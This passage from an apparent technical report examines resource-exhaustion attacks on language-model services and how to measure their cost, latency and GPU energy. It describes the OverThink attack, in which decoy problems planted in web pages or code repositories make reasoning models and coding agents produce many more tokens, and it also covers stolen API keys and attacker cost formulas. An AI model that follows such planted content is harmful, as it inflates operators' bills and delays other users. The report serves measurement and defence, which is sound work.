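| Input tokens | 7,500 | 7,880 |
| Visible output tokens | 40 | 40 |
| Hidden reasoning tokens | 560 | 3,610 |
| Charge for input | $0.45 | $0.47 |
| Charge for output and reasoning | $0.16 | $0.99 |
| Total | $0.61 | $1.46 |

Reasoning tokens rose by a factor of 6.4 but the bill rose by a factor of only 2.4, because most of the original charge was for reading the web page. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, the same calculation gives a rise from about 6 cents to 83, a factor of 15. The extra cost is nevertheless slightly lower on SQuAD, at 77 cents compared with 85 on FreshQA. At GPT-5's launch prices of $1.25 and $10, the extra cost of the FreshQA attack would be only 3 cents. A claim about cost therefore needs to state the model and the date of the price as well as the token count.

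### When the attacker pays, and when somebody else does

When attackers pay for their extra tokens at a price that covers the provider's costs, the provider makes money. Wang, Fan and colleagues argue that such an attack makes sense only if it does more damage than it costs the attacker. They therefore aim to make other users wait longer, and report that their attack costs 30 to 40 percent less than earlier ones.

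When an attacker steals a key, the password-like code that gives a program access to an account, the account holder pays for all the attacker's use. The attacker needs no special prompts, only ordinary requests for long answers. The loss depends mainly on how fast the account may generate tokens and how long the theft goes unnoticed. An attacker who keeps 50 requests running at once, each producing a token every 20 milliseconds, generates 2,500 tokens per second, or 216 million per day. At $50 per million output tokens, the price Kumar and colleagues give for Claude Fable 5, this adds $10,800 a day to the bill. In 2024 the security company Sysdig described attackers who ran language models through stolen cloud accounts, and estimated that a victim could lose more than $46,000 a day.

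This wider problem is usually called unbounded consumption. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, an entry in a security organisation's list of ten major risks for language model applications, covers applications that allow "excessive and uncontrolled inferences". This can lead to denial of service, financial loss and theft of a model by copying its behaviour. SC Media's *OWASP warns of ‘unbounded consumption’ risks in AI models* also lists "denial of wallet", an attack that aims to run up the victim's bill. The category is much broader than the attacks in this report's title because it also includes floods of ordinary requests. It describes a missing control in the application, so classifying an attack this way does not show how much the attack costs.

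Under a flat-rate plan or free tier, the price of a request doesn't depend on its length. Suppose a plan allows 100 requests a day and a normal answer takes 1,000 tokens. A customer who makes every answer 20,000 tokens long uses 2 million tokens a day instead of 100,000 for the same fee. If the company offering the plan buys its tokens from a model provider, it has to pay for the extra 1.9 million. At $10 per million, that is $19 a day, which would soon exceed most monthly subscriptions. If the company runs its own GPUs, the extra tokens use up capacity instead.

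### OverThink and poisoned content

The OverThink attack plants decoy problems in content such as web pages or code repositories. These make the victim's application send the expensive requests, so the attacker pays for none of them. The application's operator pays for the tokens if users have a free or flat-rate plan. A developer who runs a coding agent with a personal API key pays directly.

Kumar and colleagues chose decoys by measuring how many reasoning tokens they produced. A problem's difficulty for people was a poor guide to its token count. Across three models, problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad averaged 8,923 tokens, while Sudoku puzzles averaged 21,080. They suspect that models spend longest on problems with many small steps that can be checked and redone. For most tests, they used Markov decision processes, which require repeated calculations about a sequence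 of choices. They also had a language model generate variations and kept those that led to the most reasoning.

The main comparison covered nine models, with 100 questions each from FreshQA and SQuAD and 150 from MuSR, which tests reasoning over long stories. These are some of the averages:

| Model and questions | Reasoning tokens without decoy | With decoy | Factor | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
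| o1, FreshQA | 570 | 7,150 | 13 | 6,580 |
| o1, SQuAD | 160 | 7,440 | 46 | 7,280 |
| Claude 3.7, FreshQA | 340 | 1,710 | 5 | 1,370 |
| Claude 3.7, SQuAD | 140 | 2,870 | 20 | 2,730 |
| DeepSeek-R1, MuSR murder mysteries | 380 | 710 | 2 | 330 |

The factor of 46 on SQuAD is the paper's best-known result, but the decoys added only about 10 percent more tokens to o1's reasoning there than on FreshQA. The factor is larger because SQuAD questions normally need so little reasoning. Decoys tailored to the surrounding text increased reasoning more than the general ones in the table. In a smaller test with 50 FreshQA questions, the strongest tailored decoy raised GPT-5's reasoning from 560 tokens to 15,500.

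The answers gave users little reason for suspicion. On the factual questions, o1 was at least as accurate with the decoy as without it. The effect on MuSR was less consistent. Claude 3.7's accuracy on the murder mysteries fell from 80 to 66 percent, a difference of seven answers on about 50 questions.

For coding agents, the abstract reports increases of up to 17 times, but the largest average in the detailed results is 12.7 times, for OpenCode. The lower figure is safer to cite. Newer models were not more resistant. Claude Fable 5 used about 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, more than twice as many as Claude 3.7. At $50 per million, those tokens cost about 20 cents.

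These experiments placed the decoy directly in the material the model received, so they measure the cost once an application has retrieved the poisoned content, but not how often it would retrieve it. That frequency can matter more than the amplification factor. If an assistant answers 100,000 questions a day and one in 1,000 leads it to the poisoned page, the attack affects 100 requests. At the 85 cents of extra cost calculated above, the operator loses $85 a day. If every request retrieved the page, the daily loss would be $85,000.

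### Electricity and GPU time on a self-hosted model

An organisation that runs its own model pays for hardware and electricity instead of tokens. An H100 at its rated maximum of 700 watts uses 0.7 kilowatt-hours in an hour, which costs 7 cents at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour. Rental prices vary widely, but at an illustrative $3 an hour, the electricity costs about 2 percent as much as the GPU, and at half that rent, less than 5 percent. Cooling and the rest of the server add to the electricity bill, but even if they doubled it, electricity would still cost much less than the GPU.

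Lost capacity can therefore be expensive even if the electricity bill hardly changes. The A100 in the earlier KV cache example had space for about 60,000 tokens, enough for 30 requests of 2,000 tokens each or 6 requests of 10,000. If an attack lengthens every request to 10,000 tokens, the GPU can serve only a fifth as many at once. Its power may change little because it stays busy in both cases, but each token takes more energy because fewer requests share each step. To serve 30 requests at once again, the operator would need four more GPUs, which would cost $12 an hour in rent ($3 each) and 28 cents an hour in electricity (7 cents each).

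How much an attack costs the operator depends on whether anyone else needed the capacity. At night, an attack might use GPU time that the operator has already paid for and would otherwise waste, so the only added cost is electricity. At a busy hour, other users have to wait or the operator has to rent more hardware. An operator's loss estimate should therefore state how busy the server was.

### What an attack costs the attacker

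Attackers can spend money before they send the first harmful request. Wang, Fan and colleagues calculate this cost in three ways:

- If the attacker searches for a prompt on a private copy of a model, the cost is optimisation time × average GPU power × electricity price.
- If the attacker improves a prompt by repeatedly querying a paid service, the cost is the sum of the input and output charges for all the queries.
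- If the attacker simply writes a request for a long answer, the cost is the charge for that one request.

They found that plain requests cost 100 to 500 times less than the prompts that needed optimisation, and produced outputs of similar length. The gap may be larger for searches on a private model, because the first formula leaves out the cost of the GPU. Ten hours on an H100 would cost $0.70 in electricity but $30 in rent at the illustrative price above.

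Development is a one-time cost, so its importance depends on how often the attacker can reuse the result. A general OverThink decoy works with many pages and questions, whereas a tailored one needs new work for each page. Failed attempts also count. If development costs D, each attempt costs c, and a share s of N attempts succeeds, then

cost per successful attempt = (D + N × c) ÷ (N × s).

Suppose development costs $200, each attempt costs 5 cents and 40 percent of attempts succeed. With 1,000 attempts, each success costs about 63 cents, more than twelve times the price of one request. With 100,000 attempts, each success costs 13 cents.

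The victim's loss should also be averaged over all attempts. Averaging over only the successful ones exaggerates the loss, because some poisoned pages go unread and some models ignore the decoy. If 40 percent of attempts succeed, each success adds $1 to the victim's bill, and failures add nothing, the expected loss is 40 cents per attempt.

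## Timing requests

The extra tokens that raise a bill also take time to generate. How much of the delay a user notices depends on when it occurs in the request, so a single timing figure is rarely enough. Gu and colleagues point out that attack papers report slowdowns as ratios, milliseconds, frames per second and other measures that often cannot be compared. *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving* (Gaikwad, 2026) proposes common definitions. It is only a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, but its terms match those in the main testing tools.

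### How the times add up

- End-to-end latency is the time from sending a request to receiving its last token.
- Queueing delay is the time a request waits before the GPU starts work on it.
- Time to first token (TTFT) is the time from sending a request to receiving its first output token.
- Inter-token latency (ITL) is the gap between one output token and the next. An answer of 400 tokens has 399 gaps.
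- Time per output token (TPOT) is the average of those gaps for one request.

For an answer of N tokens, the times add up as follows:

TTFT = network delay + queueing delay + prefill time

end-to-end latency = TTFT + (N − 1) × TPOT

Suppose TTFT is 0.2 seconds and TPOT is 35 milliseconds.

| Output tokens | TTFT | Time after the first token | End-to-end latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.2 s | 399 × 0.035 = 14.0 s | 14.2 s |
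| 4,000 | 0.2 s | 3,999 × 0.035 = 140.0 s | 140.2 s |

An attack that makes the answer ten times as long makes the request take about ten times as long, but TTFT stays the same, and so does TPOT, apart from a possible small rise as the KV cache grows. A tester who reported only TTFT and TPOT would conclude that the attack had no effect.

The latency limits in MLPerf Inference, a set of speed tests from the industry consortium MLCommons, would not detect this attack either. For the model GPT-OSS, MLCommons (2026) requires a P99 TTFT of at most 3 seconds and a P99 TPOT of at most 80 milliseconds in its server test. Both answers in the table meet those limits. An older MLPerf test, for the model GPT-J, timed only the last token and allowed 20 seconds, so the short answer would have passed and the long one would have failed. MLCommons has since switched to TTFT and TPOT, which makes sense for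 comparing hardware because a system shouldn't lose points when a question needs a long answer. However, a test of an attack on output length also needs to measure end-to-end latency.

### What each number means for the person waiting

TTFT is how long a user waits for the first text, and TPOT determines how fast the rest appears. Gaikwad equates a TPOT of 50 milliseconds with about 900 English words a minute, so 35 milliseconds is nearly 1,300 words a minute, much faster than most people read. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* that chat users don't suffer as long as text appears at least as fast as they read, whereas code is usually useful only when complete. In the example above, a chat user could start reading either answer after 0.2 seconds, but a program that needs the complete answer would wait 126 seconds longer for the long one.

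When a model's reasoning is hidden, the user may see nothing until the reasoning ends. At 35 milliseconds per token, the 3,050 reasoning tokens that the OverThink decoy added on GPT-5 would delay the first visible word by about 107 seconds. A server timer that stops at the first reasoning token would still show 0.2 seconds.

According to NVIDIA's *Metrics*, its testing tool AIPerf ignores empty first responses, and other tools may count them, so a report of TTFT has to specify which token ended the measurement. If the service sends its whole answer at once instead of streaming it, TTFT equals end-to-end latency.

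TPOT can hide a long pause because it is an average. If one of the 399 gaps in the short answer lasts 5 seconds, TPOT rises only from 35 to 47 milliseconds. The same pause in the long answer raises it to 36 milliseconds. Such pauses can occur when the server interrupts a request in order to free memory, so Gaikwad suggests also reporting the longest gap in each request.

Pooling the gaps between tokens from all requests skews the result toward requests with long outputs. If 90 ordinary requests produce 400 tokens each and 10 attack requests produce 4,000 each, more than half of the gaps come from the attack requests. Averaging time per output token (TPOT) over requests gives each request the same weight.

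### Running the test

1. Fix the configuration. In addition to matching the model, settings and hardware, the tester should record the version of the serving software and keep it the same for attack and baseline. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran one model on one H100 with the same 256 prompts and got 24 output tokens per second with simple software that handled one request at a time, and 13,393 with vLLM.
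2. Warm up the server. The first requests are often slow because the software is still compiling code and reserving memory. Gaikwad (2026), in *Benchmarking Methodology for Large Language Model Serving*, requires at least 100 requests or 10,000 output tokens before measurement, whichever is greater, and suggests checking that repeated test requests differ by less than 10 percent. The load-testing tool in vLLM sends no warm-up requests by default.
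3. Wait for the GPU before reading the clock. A program hands work to the GPU and carries on before the GPU finishes. Code that calls the model directly therefore has to pause until the GPU is done, both before starting the timer and before stopping it. A client that waits for the text of each token doesn't need this step, because the text cannot arrive before the GPU has computed it.
4. Choose where to measure. Timing at the client includes the network and is closest to what the user experiences. Timing at the server can separate queueing delay from prefill. Subtracting a time on one machine from a time on another requires synchronised clocks, and Gaikwad asks for an accuracy of 10 milliseconds or better.
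5. Control prompt caching. If a test repeats a prompt, the server may use cached input tokens, which shortens TTFT. A tester who repeats one benign prompt but uses a new attack prompt each time could mistake this saving for an effect of the attack. Caching should be off for both or equally available to both.
6. Alternate attack and benign requests when timing them individually. If all the benign requests run first, any slow change in the server or network looks like an effect of the attack.
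7. Repeat the whole test. Gaikwad asks for at least three independent runs when comparing systems.

Three runs leave a lot of uncertainty. If results vary roughly in a bell curve, the 95 percent confidence interval for the mean is

mean ± t × SD ÷ √(number of runs),

where SD is the standard deviation between runs and t is a factor that allows for the small number of runs. With three runs, t is 4.30 and the interval extends 2.5 standard deviations each way. With five, it extends 1.2. The draft IETF's *AI Inference Fabric Benchmarking* (2026), which covers the networks that connect GPUs, asks for 20 trials of at least 60 seconds each, which would narrow the interval to about half a standard deviation each way.

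Verma's results show why configuration and repeats both matter. Verma raised one vLLM setting, the maximum number of tokens the server processes in one step, from 512 to 2,048, and ran each test five times. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the average TTFT fell from 103.2 to 71.7 milliseconds. The standard deviations were 2.8 and 1.7, which give confidence intervals of about 100 to 107 and 70 to 74, so the difference is clearly real. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the same change raised the average TTFT from 4.5 to 9.4 seconds. If a tester ran the benign requests before this change and the attack requests after it, the attack would appear to double the larger model's TTFT even if it had no effect.

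### Closed APIs

A tester who uses a commercial model through its API can time requests only from outside the provider's system, so three things can change the measured times without the tester knowing.

Network delay affects time to first token (TTFT) most. A delay of 100 milliseconds is half of a 0.2-second TTFT but makes almost no difference to a request that takes 140 seconds. The tester can measure the delay separately and report it alongside the results.

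The provider's load is usually a bigger problem. If a tester runs the benign requests at night, when TPOT is 20 milliseconds, and the attack requests at midday, when it is 40, the attack requests will take about twice as long for the same number of output tokens, even though the attack itself added no delay. Sending benign and attack requests in random order over several days reduces this error. Load matters most when a service is nearly full. For this reason, MLCommons designed MLPerf Endpoints, an API benchmark first demonstrated in March 2026, to measure each service at several levels of concurrency.

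Providers can also change the model, the GPUs or the serving software without changing the model's name. Sending the same set of benign prompts at the start, middle and end of the test helps detect this. If the answers become longer, the provider has probably changed the model or its settings. If only TPOT changes, the cause is more likely to be load or hardware. A change in TTFT alone points to the queue, the network or caching.

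If a safety filter rejects an attack prompt, the refusal arrives quickly, and including it lowers the attack's average latency. The tester should report the share of requests refused and the latency of the rest.

### Percentiles and how many requests they need

P50, the median, is the latency that half of all requests do not exceed. P95 and P99 are the latencies that 95 and 99 percent of requests do not exceed. Suppose that out of 1,000 requests, 940 take 2 seconds, 45 take 5 seconds and 15 take 60 seconds. P50 is then 2 seconds, P95 is 5 and P99 is 60. The mean is about 3 seconds, although none of the requests took 3 seconds.

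The tester should calculate latency percentiles for benign requests separately. If 2 percent of all requests come from an attacker and take 140 seconds, the overall P99 is 140 seconds even if other users wait no longer than usual.

A stable P99 needs many requests because only one in a hundred is slower. A sample of 10 requests has a 90 percent chance of including none from the slowest 1 percent of traffic, and a sample of 200 still has a 13 percent chance. An example in vLLM's *Benchmark CLI* prints a P99 from 10 requests, and that value is close to the slowest of the ten.

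Gaikwad sets a minimum of 1,000 requests and states that this puts P99 within 10 percent of its true value, with 95 percent confidence. That depends on how latencies vary. With 1,000 independent requests, the number faster than the true P99 has a standard deviation of

√(1,000 × 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 3.1.

The 95 percent interval therefore runs roughly from the 984th fastest request to the 996th. In the example above, the 984th took 5 seconds and the 996th took 60, so the test could not distinguish a mild delay from a serious one. With 10,000 requests in the same proportions, the interval would run from about the 9,880th to the 9,920th, and both would take 60 seconds.

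A test therefore needs at least 1,000 benign requests, and a claim that depends on P99 is much safer with 10,000. An older table in MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* lists 270,336 queries for the MLPerf server test, enough to estimate the share of late requests to within about 0.05 percentage points with 99 percent confidence, but few attack tests need that much precision. Requests within a run are not independent, so several shorter runs may provide more information than a single run of 10,000.

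### How a load generator can hide the queue

A load generator is a program that sends test requests. A closed-loop generator keeps a fixed number of requests in progress and sends a new one only when a reply arrives. An open-loop generator follows a schedule of arrival times regardless of the replies. MLPerf's single-stream test is closed-loop and waits for each reply before sending the next request, while its server test is open-loop and sends requests at random times with a fixed average rate (a Poisson process).

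The choice of load generator can decide whether an attack appears harmful. For example, a server that handles 10 requests at a time and takes 1 second for each can complete 10 per second. Normal traffic is 8 evenly spaced requests per second. An attack then doubles the time per request to 2 seconds, which cuts capacity to 5 per second. The closed-loop generator in this example keeps 8 requests in progress.

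| | Before the attack, either method | Under attack, closed loop | Under attack, open loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent per second | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Requests completed per second | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| Requests in the queue after 60 seconds | 0 | 0 | 180 |
| Latency of a request sent after 60 seconds | 1 s | 2 s | 38 s |

The closed-loop test shows a latency of 2 seconds however long it runs. Its generator halves the traffic when the server slows, so no queue forms. In the open-loop test, the queue grows by 3 requests every second. A request that arrives after a minute waits 36 seconds in the queue and then takes 2 seconds to process.

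An open-loop test is better for estimating delays on a public service, because real users don't usually stop arriving when someone else's request is slow. A closed-loop test is appropriate for a program that makes one call at a time, such as a simple agent, and for measuring how long a request takes without a queue.

Testing tools don't always make the difference obvious. By default, vLLM's tool sends all its requests at once, so TTFT depends mostly on each request's place in the queue. The tester can set an arrival rate, but if the server slows down, a limit on concurrent requests can keep the actual rate below the one set. The test then behaves like a closed loop, even though its settings specify a schedule. According to vLLM's guide, the most common setup for testing production servers combines an unlimited rate with such a limit. This works well for finding maximum throughput, but it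 doesn't show how a queue grows under normal traffic.

A server's maximum throughput overstates how many users it can serve within latency limits. MLCommons advises testers of Llama 2 70B that a system can usually meet the latency limits at about 80 percent of the rate it reaches when all requests are available from the start. On some systems, the figure is below 50 percent.

Even an open-loop test can mislead if it is too short. Verma sent 200 requests at average rates of 4, 16 and 64 per second, each with 128 output tokens, and the server completed 3.77, 12.79 and 31.46 per second. Verma concluded that the server was saturated at the highest rate. But the median TTFT there was only 84 milliseconds, so there was hardly any queue. Dividing 200 by each completion rate gives the length of each test:

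| Requests sent per second | Time needed to send 200 | Length of the test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50.0 s | 53.1 s | 3.1 s |
| 16 | 12.5 s | 15.6 s | 3.1 s |
| 64 | 3.1 s | 6.4 s | 3.2 s |

The difference is about 3 seconds every time. In another of Verma's tests with the same model and software, the gap between tokens averaged about 24 milliseconds, so 128 tokens would also take about 3 seconds. The completion rate was probably low because the calculation included the wait for the last answers, and the server may have had plenty of capacity left. In a 60-second test, those 3 seconds would have lowered the rate only from 64 to about 61. Gaikwad requires at least 60 seconds at each rate, recommends 300, and excludes the first tenth of the test, when the load is still building up.

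### Common mistakes and their signs

Some benchmark settings can remove the effect that an attack test is meant to measure. When vLLM's tool loads the tester's own prompts, it limits each answer to 256 tokens by default, so an attack that would have produced 4,000 tokens appears almost harmless. Another option makes the model ignore the end-of-sequence token, so every answer continues to a set length. NVIDIA's *Run benchmarking with trtllm-serve* uses that option in its example, which is reasonable for comparing hardware, but in an attack test it would make benign answers as long as attack answers.

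Timeouts cause a similar error. If the client gives up after 60 seconds and the tester analyses only completed requests, any answer that would take 140 seconds is missing from the results. The tester should count timed-out requests as taking at least 60 seconds and report how many there were.

| Mistake | Sign in the data |
|---|---|
| No warm-up | The first requests are slow and later ones settle at a lower latency |
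| Reading the clock before the GPU finishes | Times are implausibly short and hardly change with the length of the prompt |
| Uncontrolled prompt caching | TTFT drops sharply the second time a prompt appears |
| Streaming switched off | TTFT equals end-to-end latency |
| Counting each network message as one token | The count is lower than in the usage record, and TPOT looks too long |
| A fixed or very low output length | Many answers have exactly the same number of tokens |
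| Leaving out timeouts | Fewer requests finish than the tester sent, and no latency exceeds the timeout |
| An unintended closed loop | The sending rate falls whenever replies slow down |
| A load generator that can't keep up | Requests leave later than scheduled although the server is not busy |
| A test that is too short | The completion rate is below the sending rate, but TTFT stays low |
| A change in the provider's load | Benign control requests slow down at the same time as attack requests |

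## Measuring GPU energy

Latency shows how long the GPU worked but not how much power it drew, so energy must be measured separately. Most studies do this by reading the GPU's sensors through NVIDIA's NVML library. NVML provides two ways to measure energy, and the choice between them matters most when requests are short.

### Sampled power and the energy counter

The older route is to sample power. A program asks NVML for the GPU's power many times during a run and adds up the area under the curve. The usual method is the trapezoidal rule, which assumes that power changes in a straight line between readings:

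energy ≈ Σ ½ (Pᵢ + Pᵢ₊₁) × (tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ)

Pᵢ is the power reading at time tᵢ. Suppose a request lasts 2 seconds and the program takes a reading every half second.

| Interval | Power at start and end | Average power | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 s | 120 W, 400 W | 260 W | 130 J |
| 0.5 to 1 s | 400 W, 500 W | 450 W | 225 J |
| 1 to 1.5 s | 500 W, 500 W | 500 W | 250 J |
| 1.5 to 2 s | 500 W, 300 W | 400 W | 200 J |
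| Total | | | 805 J |

The other route uses a counter that keeps a running total of the GPU's energy, much like a household electricity meter. The program reads it twice:

energy = counter at the end − counter at the start

NVML gives the total in millijoules. If the counter goes from 84,120,000 to 84,932,000, the GPU has used 812,000 millijoules, or 812 joules.

Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, used the energy counter for their results on H100 and H200 GPUs and sampled power only as a rough check. On those GPUs, NVML's power reading is a one-second average, too coarse for a short answer. They called NVML from inside the test program because nvidia-smi, the command-line tool that prints similar readings, must restart for every query.

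The counter advances in steps, so it is also unreliable for very short runs. Chkir, Danish and colleagues (2026) generated at least 200 tokens per measurement on an A100 in *Understanding the Energy Scaling of Large Language Model Inference Across Context Lengths*. That took about 2 seconds, long enough for the counter to update several times.

### What a power reading covers

The update interval is the time between new power values. A program that reads the power more often than this gets repeated values. The averaging window is the period each value covers, and it can be longer or shorter than the update interval.

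Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-Time Power Measurements*, determined the update interval and the averaging window for more than 70 GPUs. They ran a program that switched between high and low power in step with the updates. A steady reading halfway between the two levels meant the window covered the whole interval, while a fluctuating reading meant it covered only part.

| GPU and reading | Averaging window | Update interval |
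|---|---|---|
| V100 | 10 ms | 20 ms |
| A100 | 25 ms | 100 ms |
| RTX 3090, default | 1 s | 100 ms |
| RTX 3090, "instant" | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| H100, default | 1 s | 100 ms |
| H100, "instant" | 25 ms | 100 ms |

The default window also depends on the driver. On the RTX 3090, it was one second before March 2023, a tenth of a second in one driver version, and one second again after that.

Averaging power over a one-second window makes short requests appear to use less energy than they do. Suppose a GPU draws 120 watts when idle and 400 when busy. An ordinary request takes half a second, and an attack makes it take 5 seconds. At the start of each request, the window still covers mostly idle time, so the average takes a full second to rise from 120 to 400 watts.

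| | Ordinary request | Attack request | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| True energy | 200 J | 2,000 J | 10 |
| Energy from the one-second average | 95 J | 1,860 J | 19.6 |

The measurement misses more than half of the ordinary request's energy but only 7 percent of the attack's, so a tenfold increase looks almost twentyfold.

The A100's power readings cover only 25 of every 100 milliseconds, so they miss whatever the GPU draws in the other 75. Yang and colleagues got readings from 80 to 200 watts for the same short program, depending on which moments the readings covered. This error can go in either direction, so it mainly adds scatter.

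Wang, Xiao and colleagues used sampled nvidia-smi readings on A100s for the energy results mentioned earlier. Their finding that decode uses nearly all the energy probably holds, because decode lasted much longer than prefill. But a 46-millisecond prefill can fall entirely between two sampling windows, so measuring the energy of one short prefill would require repeating it many times.

### The errors found in 2023

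To measure how large the errors become in practice, Yang and colleagues put an independent power meter from ElmorLabs between the power supply and the GPU and recorded 5,000 readings per second. The meter left out only a minor 3.3-volt supply of at most 10 watts. They could use it only on the roughly 20 GPUs they had physical access to. The full set of GPUs in the study covered 12 generations of NVIDIA hardware and included ten A100s and ten H100s.

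They then measured nine programs, among them matrix arithmetic, image compression and three neural networks. The naive method was to run each program once and take the readings at face value. Its error reached 70 percent and averaged 39.27 percent. The practice they recommend instead has four parts:

- Repeat the program 32 times, or until the run has lasted at least 5 seconds.
- If the averaging window is shorter than the update interval, spread eight short pauses among the repetitions, so that the windows fall on different parts of the program.
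- Carry out four separate trials with a random delay between them.
- Discard the readings from the period when reported power is still rising, and shift the rest earlier to line them up with the GPU's activity.

This brought the average error down to 4.89 percent. Nearly all of the remaining error came from the sensors. Each card reads high or low by its own fixed percentage, usually no more than 5. NVIDIA documents an accuracy of within 5 watts, but 5 percent of an H100's 700 watts is 35 watts. Repeating the measurement on the same card doesn't reduce the error, because every reading is off by the same percentage.

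If a card reads 5 percent low, it does so for both the attack and the baseline, so the amplification factor hardly changes. But if the tester measures the baseline on one card and the attack on another, the two cards may be wrong in opposite directions, and the sensors alone can produce a difference of 10 percent.

The figures of 70 and 39 percent come from an RTX 3090 and an A100, and none of the nine programs was a modern language model generating text. A single request that lasts a second or less resembles the naive case, but the sampling error should be far smaller over an hour of steady traffic on a full server.

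### H100, H200 and newer GPUs

Yang and colleagues determined the H100's averaging windows but did not run their energy error tests on it. They describe the default one-second reading as a running average of the "instant" readings. If that is right, it has the same gaps. They tested only power readings, not the energy counter. The counter avoids the slow climb of the one-second average, which is a good reason to prefer it on an H100 or H200, but it presumably relies on the same sensors, so a tester should still allow for an error of about 5 percent.

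The GH200 combines an H100-class GPU with a CPU in one package. Yang and colleagues found that its "instant" power reading includes the CPU, whereas the default reading covers only the GPU. Using the default reading for the baseline and the instant reading for the attack would therefore increase the measured energy even if the attack had no effect.

*Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) extends the evidence to three newer Blackwell systems: the RTX 5090, the RTX PRO 6000 and the small GB10 desktop. Yang and Armour ran 86 downloadable models on entire benchmarks and kept the server fully loaded throughout. For most systems, they calculated energy by integrating sampled power, and a one-second window hardly affects the result in runs that long.

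Repeated attempts at the same benchmark still differed by about 7 percent in energy, partly, no doubt, because the outputs differed. If single runs vary by 7 percent, the difference between the averages of ten attack runs and ten benign runs has a standard error of

7% × √(2/10) ≈ 3%.

Such a test can detect a 10 percent increase but not a 3 percent increase, the largest reported in the later study of image classifiers.

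For a GPU with no published averaging window, a tester can run the program that Yang and colleagues released with their study.

### A procedure for one GPU

1. Use the same card for the attack and the baseline, and record the driver version, power limit and clock settings. Yang and Armour left every power limit at its default. Locking the clock speed makes runs more repeatable, but the result may not hold for a server that adjusts its own speed.
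2. Warm up the GPU until its power and temperature settle. A hot chip leaks more current and so uses slightly more energy for the same work. Chkir and colleagues used 2 warm-up runs and Vellaisamy and colleagues used 10. Neither number guarantees a stable temperature, so the tester should record it before and after each run.
3. Measure idle power for a minute or so with the model loaded and no requests in progress.
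4. Make every run long enough, which means at least 5 seconds with sampled power and at least 2 with the counter. If an ordinary request takes half a second, the tester can send it 20 times in a row and divide the energy by 20. Prompt caching has to be off, or the repeats will skip most of prefill.
5. Synchronise the readings with the work. As when timing requests, the program has to wait for the GPU to finish before it takes each of the two counter readings. Chkir and colleagues also paused for 20 milliseconds before and after each measurement. If the model runs on several GPUs, the tester adds up their energy.
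6. Alternate attack and benign runs, with a random pause between them, and do at least ten of each.
7. Divide energy by time as a check. An average of 900 watts on a 700-watt GPU, or one below idle power, means that the readings and the timer don't match.

Chkir and colleagues' results show why alternating matters. In one experiment, Gemma-2-2B used 2.33 joules per output token after a 128-token prompt. In another, with the same prompt length and apparently also one request at a time, it used 3.67 joules, 58 percent more. For OPT-1.3B, the results of the same two experiments agreed to within 1 percent. A scheduler assigned each job to a machine, so the Gemma runs may have used different cards. Whatever the reason, a tester who measured the baseline in the first experiment and an attack in the second would have reported a 58 percent increase even if the attack had no effect.

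Energy benchmarks commonly discard the start and end of each run. Yang and Armour, for example, removed the first 10 percent and the last 15 percent, when the server was filling up or emptying. This makes sense for comparing models on a full server, but in an attack test the longest outputs finish last, so cutting off the end may remove much of the energy that the attack added. To calculate energy per request, the tester should keep the whole run, from the first request to the last token.

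Published figures for energy per token also cover different parts of a request. Chkir and colleagues measured only decode, while Vellaisamy and colleagues divided the energy of the whole request, including prefill, by the number of output tokens. For a long prompt with a short answer, the second method gives a higher figure for the same GPU work.

### When to subtract idle power

The tester can report all the energy used during a request, or subtract the part that an idle GPU would have used anyway:

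net energy = total energy − idle power × time

Vellaisamy and colleagues measure idle power with the model in memory, the software ready and no work in progress. This is the right baseline for a server waiting for requests, though a GPU with no model loaded may draw less power.

Suppose idle power is 120 watts. An ordinary request takes 10 seconds at 300 watts, and an attack request takes 40 seconds at 200 watts.

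| | Ordinary request | Attack request | Factor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total energy | 3,000 J | 8,000 J | 2.7 | 5,000 J |
| Net energy | 1,800 J | 3,200 J | 1.8 | 1,400 J |

If the server is on all day, the attack adds 1,400 joules to its electricity use. In one minute with the ordinary request, the server uses 3,000 joules for the request and 6,000 for the 50 idle seconds, or 9,000 in all. In one minute with the attack request, it uses 8,000 joules for the request and 2,400 for the 20 idle seconds, or 10,400 in all. The 5,000-joule difference between the two requests alone would greatly overstate the added electricity.

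Total energy is the better measure when the GPU would otherwise be off, as with a cloud machine that starts on demand or a phone that could have gone to sleep. It is also the better measure of a service's overall energy use, because the operator has to keep idle GPUs running.

When a server handles many requests at once, they share its idle power. Subtracting 120 watts of idle power from each request separately would remove it many times over. The tester should compare the server's energy use with and without the attack traffic over periods of equal length.

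### From the GPU to the whole data centre

NVML covers only the GPU. The server's processors, memory, fans and power supplies also use energy, as does the building's cooling system. *TokenPowerBench* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that can measure energy at several levels, depending on the tester's access. The last row of the table covers more than the benchmark's instruments measure.

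| Boundary | Instrument | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | NVML or DCGM, NVIDIA's tool for data centres | The GPU and usually its memory |
| Processor and main memory | RAPL, energy counters in Intel processors | The work of preparing requests and controlling the GPU |
| Whole server | IPMI, the server's built-in management interface, or a metered power strip in the rack | Fans, network cards and the rest of the server |
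| Data centre | The building's electricity meters | Cooling and losses in power distribution |

A tester can add GPU, processor and memory energy together, but the whole-server figure already includes all three, so adding it would count them twice. Niu and colleagues report that GPUs typically account for more than 60 percent of a server's energy and fans for only a few percent. If GPUs account for 60 percent, the whole server uses about 1.7 times the energy NVML reports for the GPUs.

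TokenPowerBench also labels each power sample as prefill or decode and adds up each group separately. This works when each phase lasts much longer than the averaging window. With a one-second average, most of the energy of a short prefill would be counted as decode. Labels also become ambiguous under continuous batching, because the GPU may be processing one user's prompt while generating another user's answer.

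The choice of which components to count can reverse a comparison between machines. Yang and Armour found that the GB10 used 0.61 times the energy of an RTX PRO 6000 when they counted only the GB10's GPU. When they counted its whole package, including the processor and memory, it used 1.03 times as much. The GPU-only comparison was unfair because the RTX PRO 6000's reading already includes its memory.

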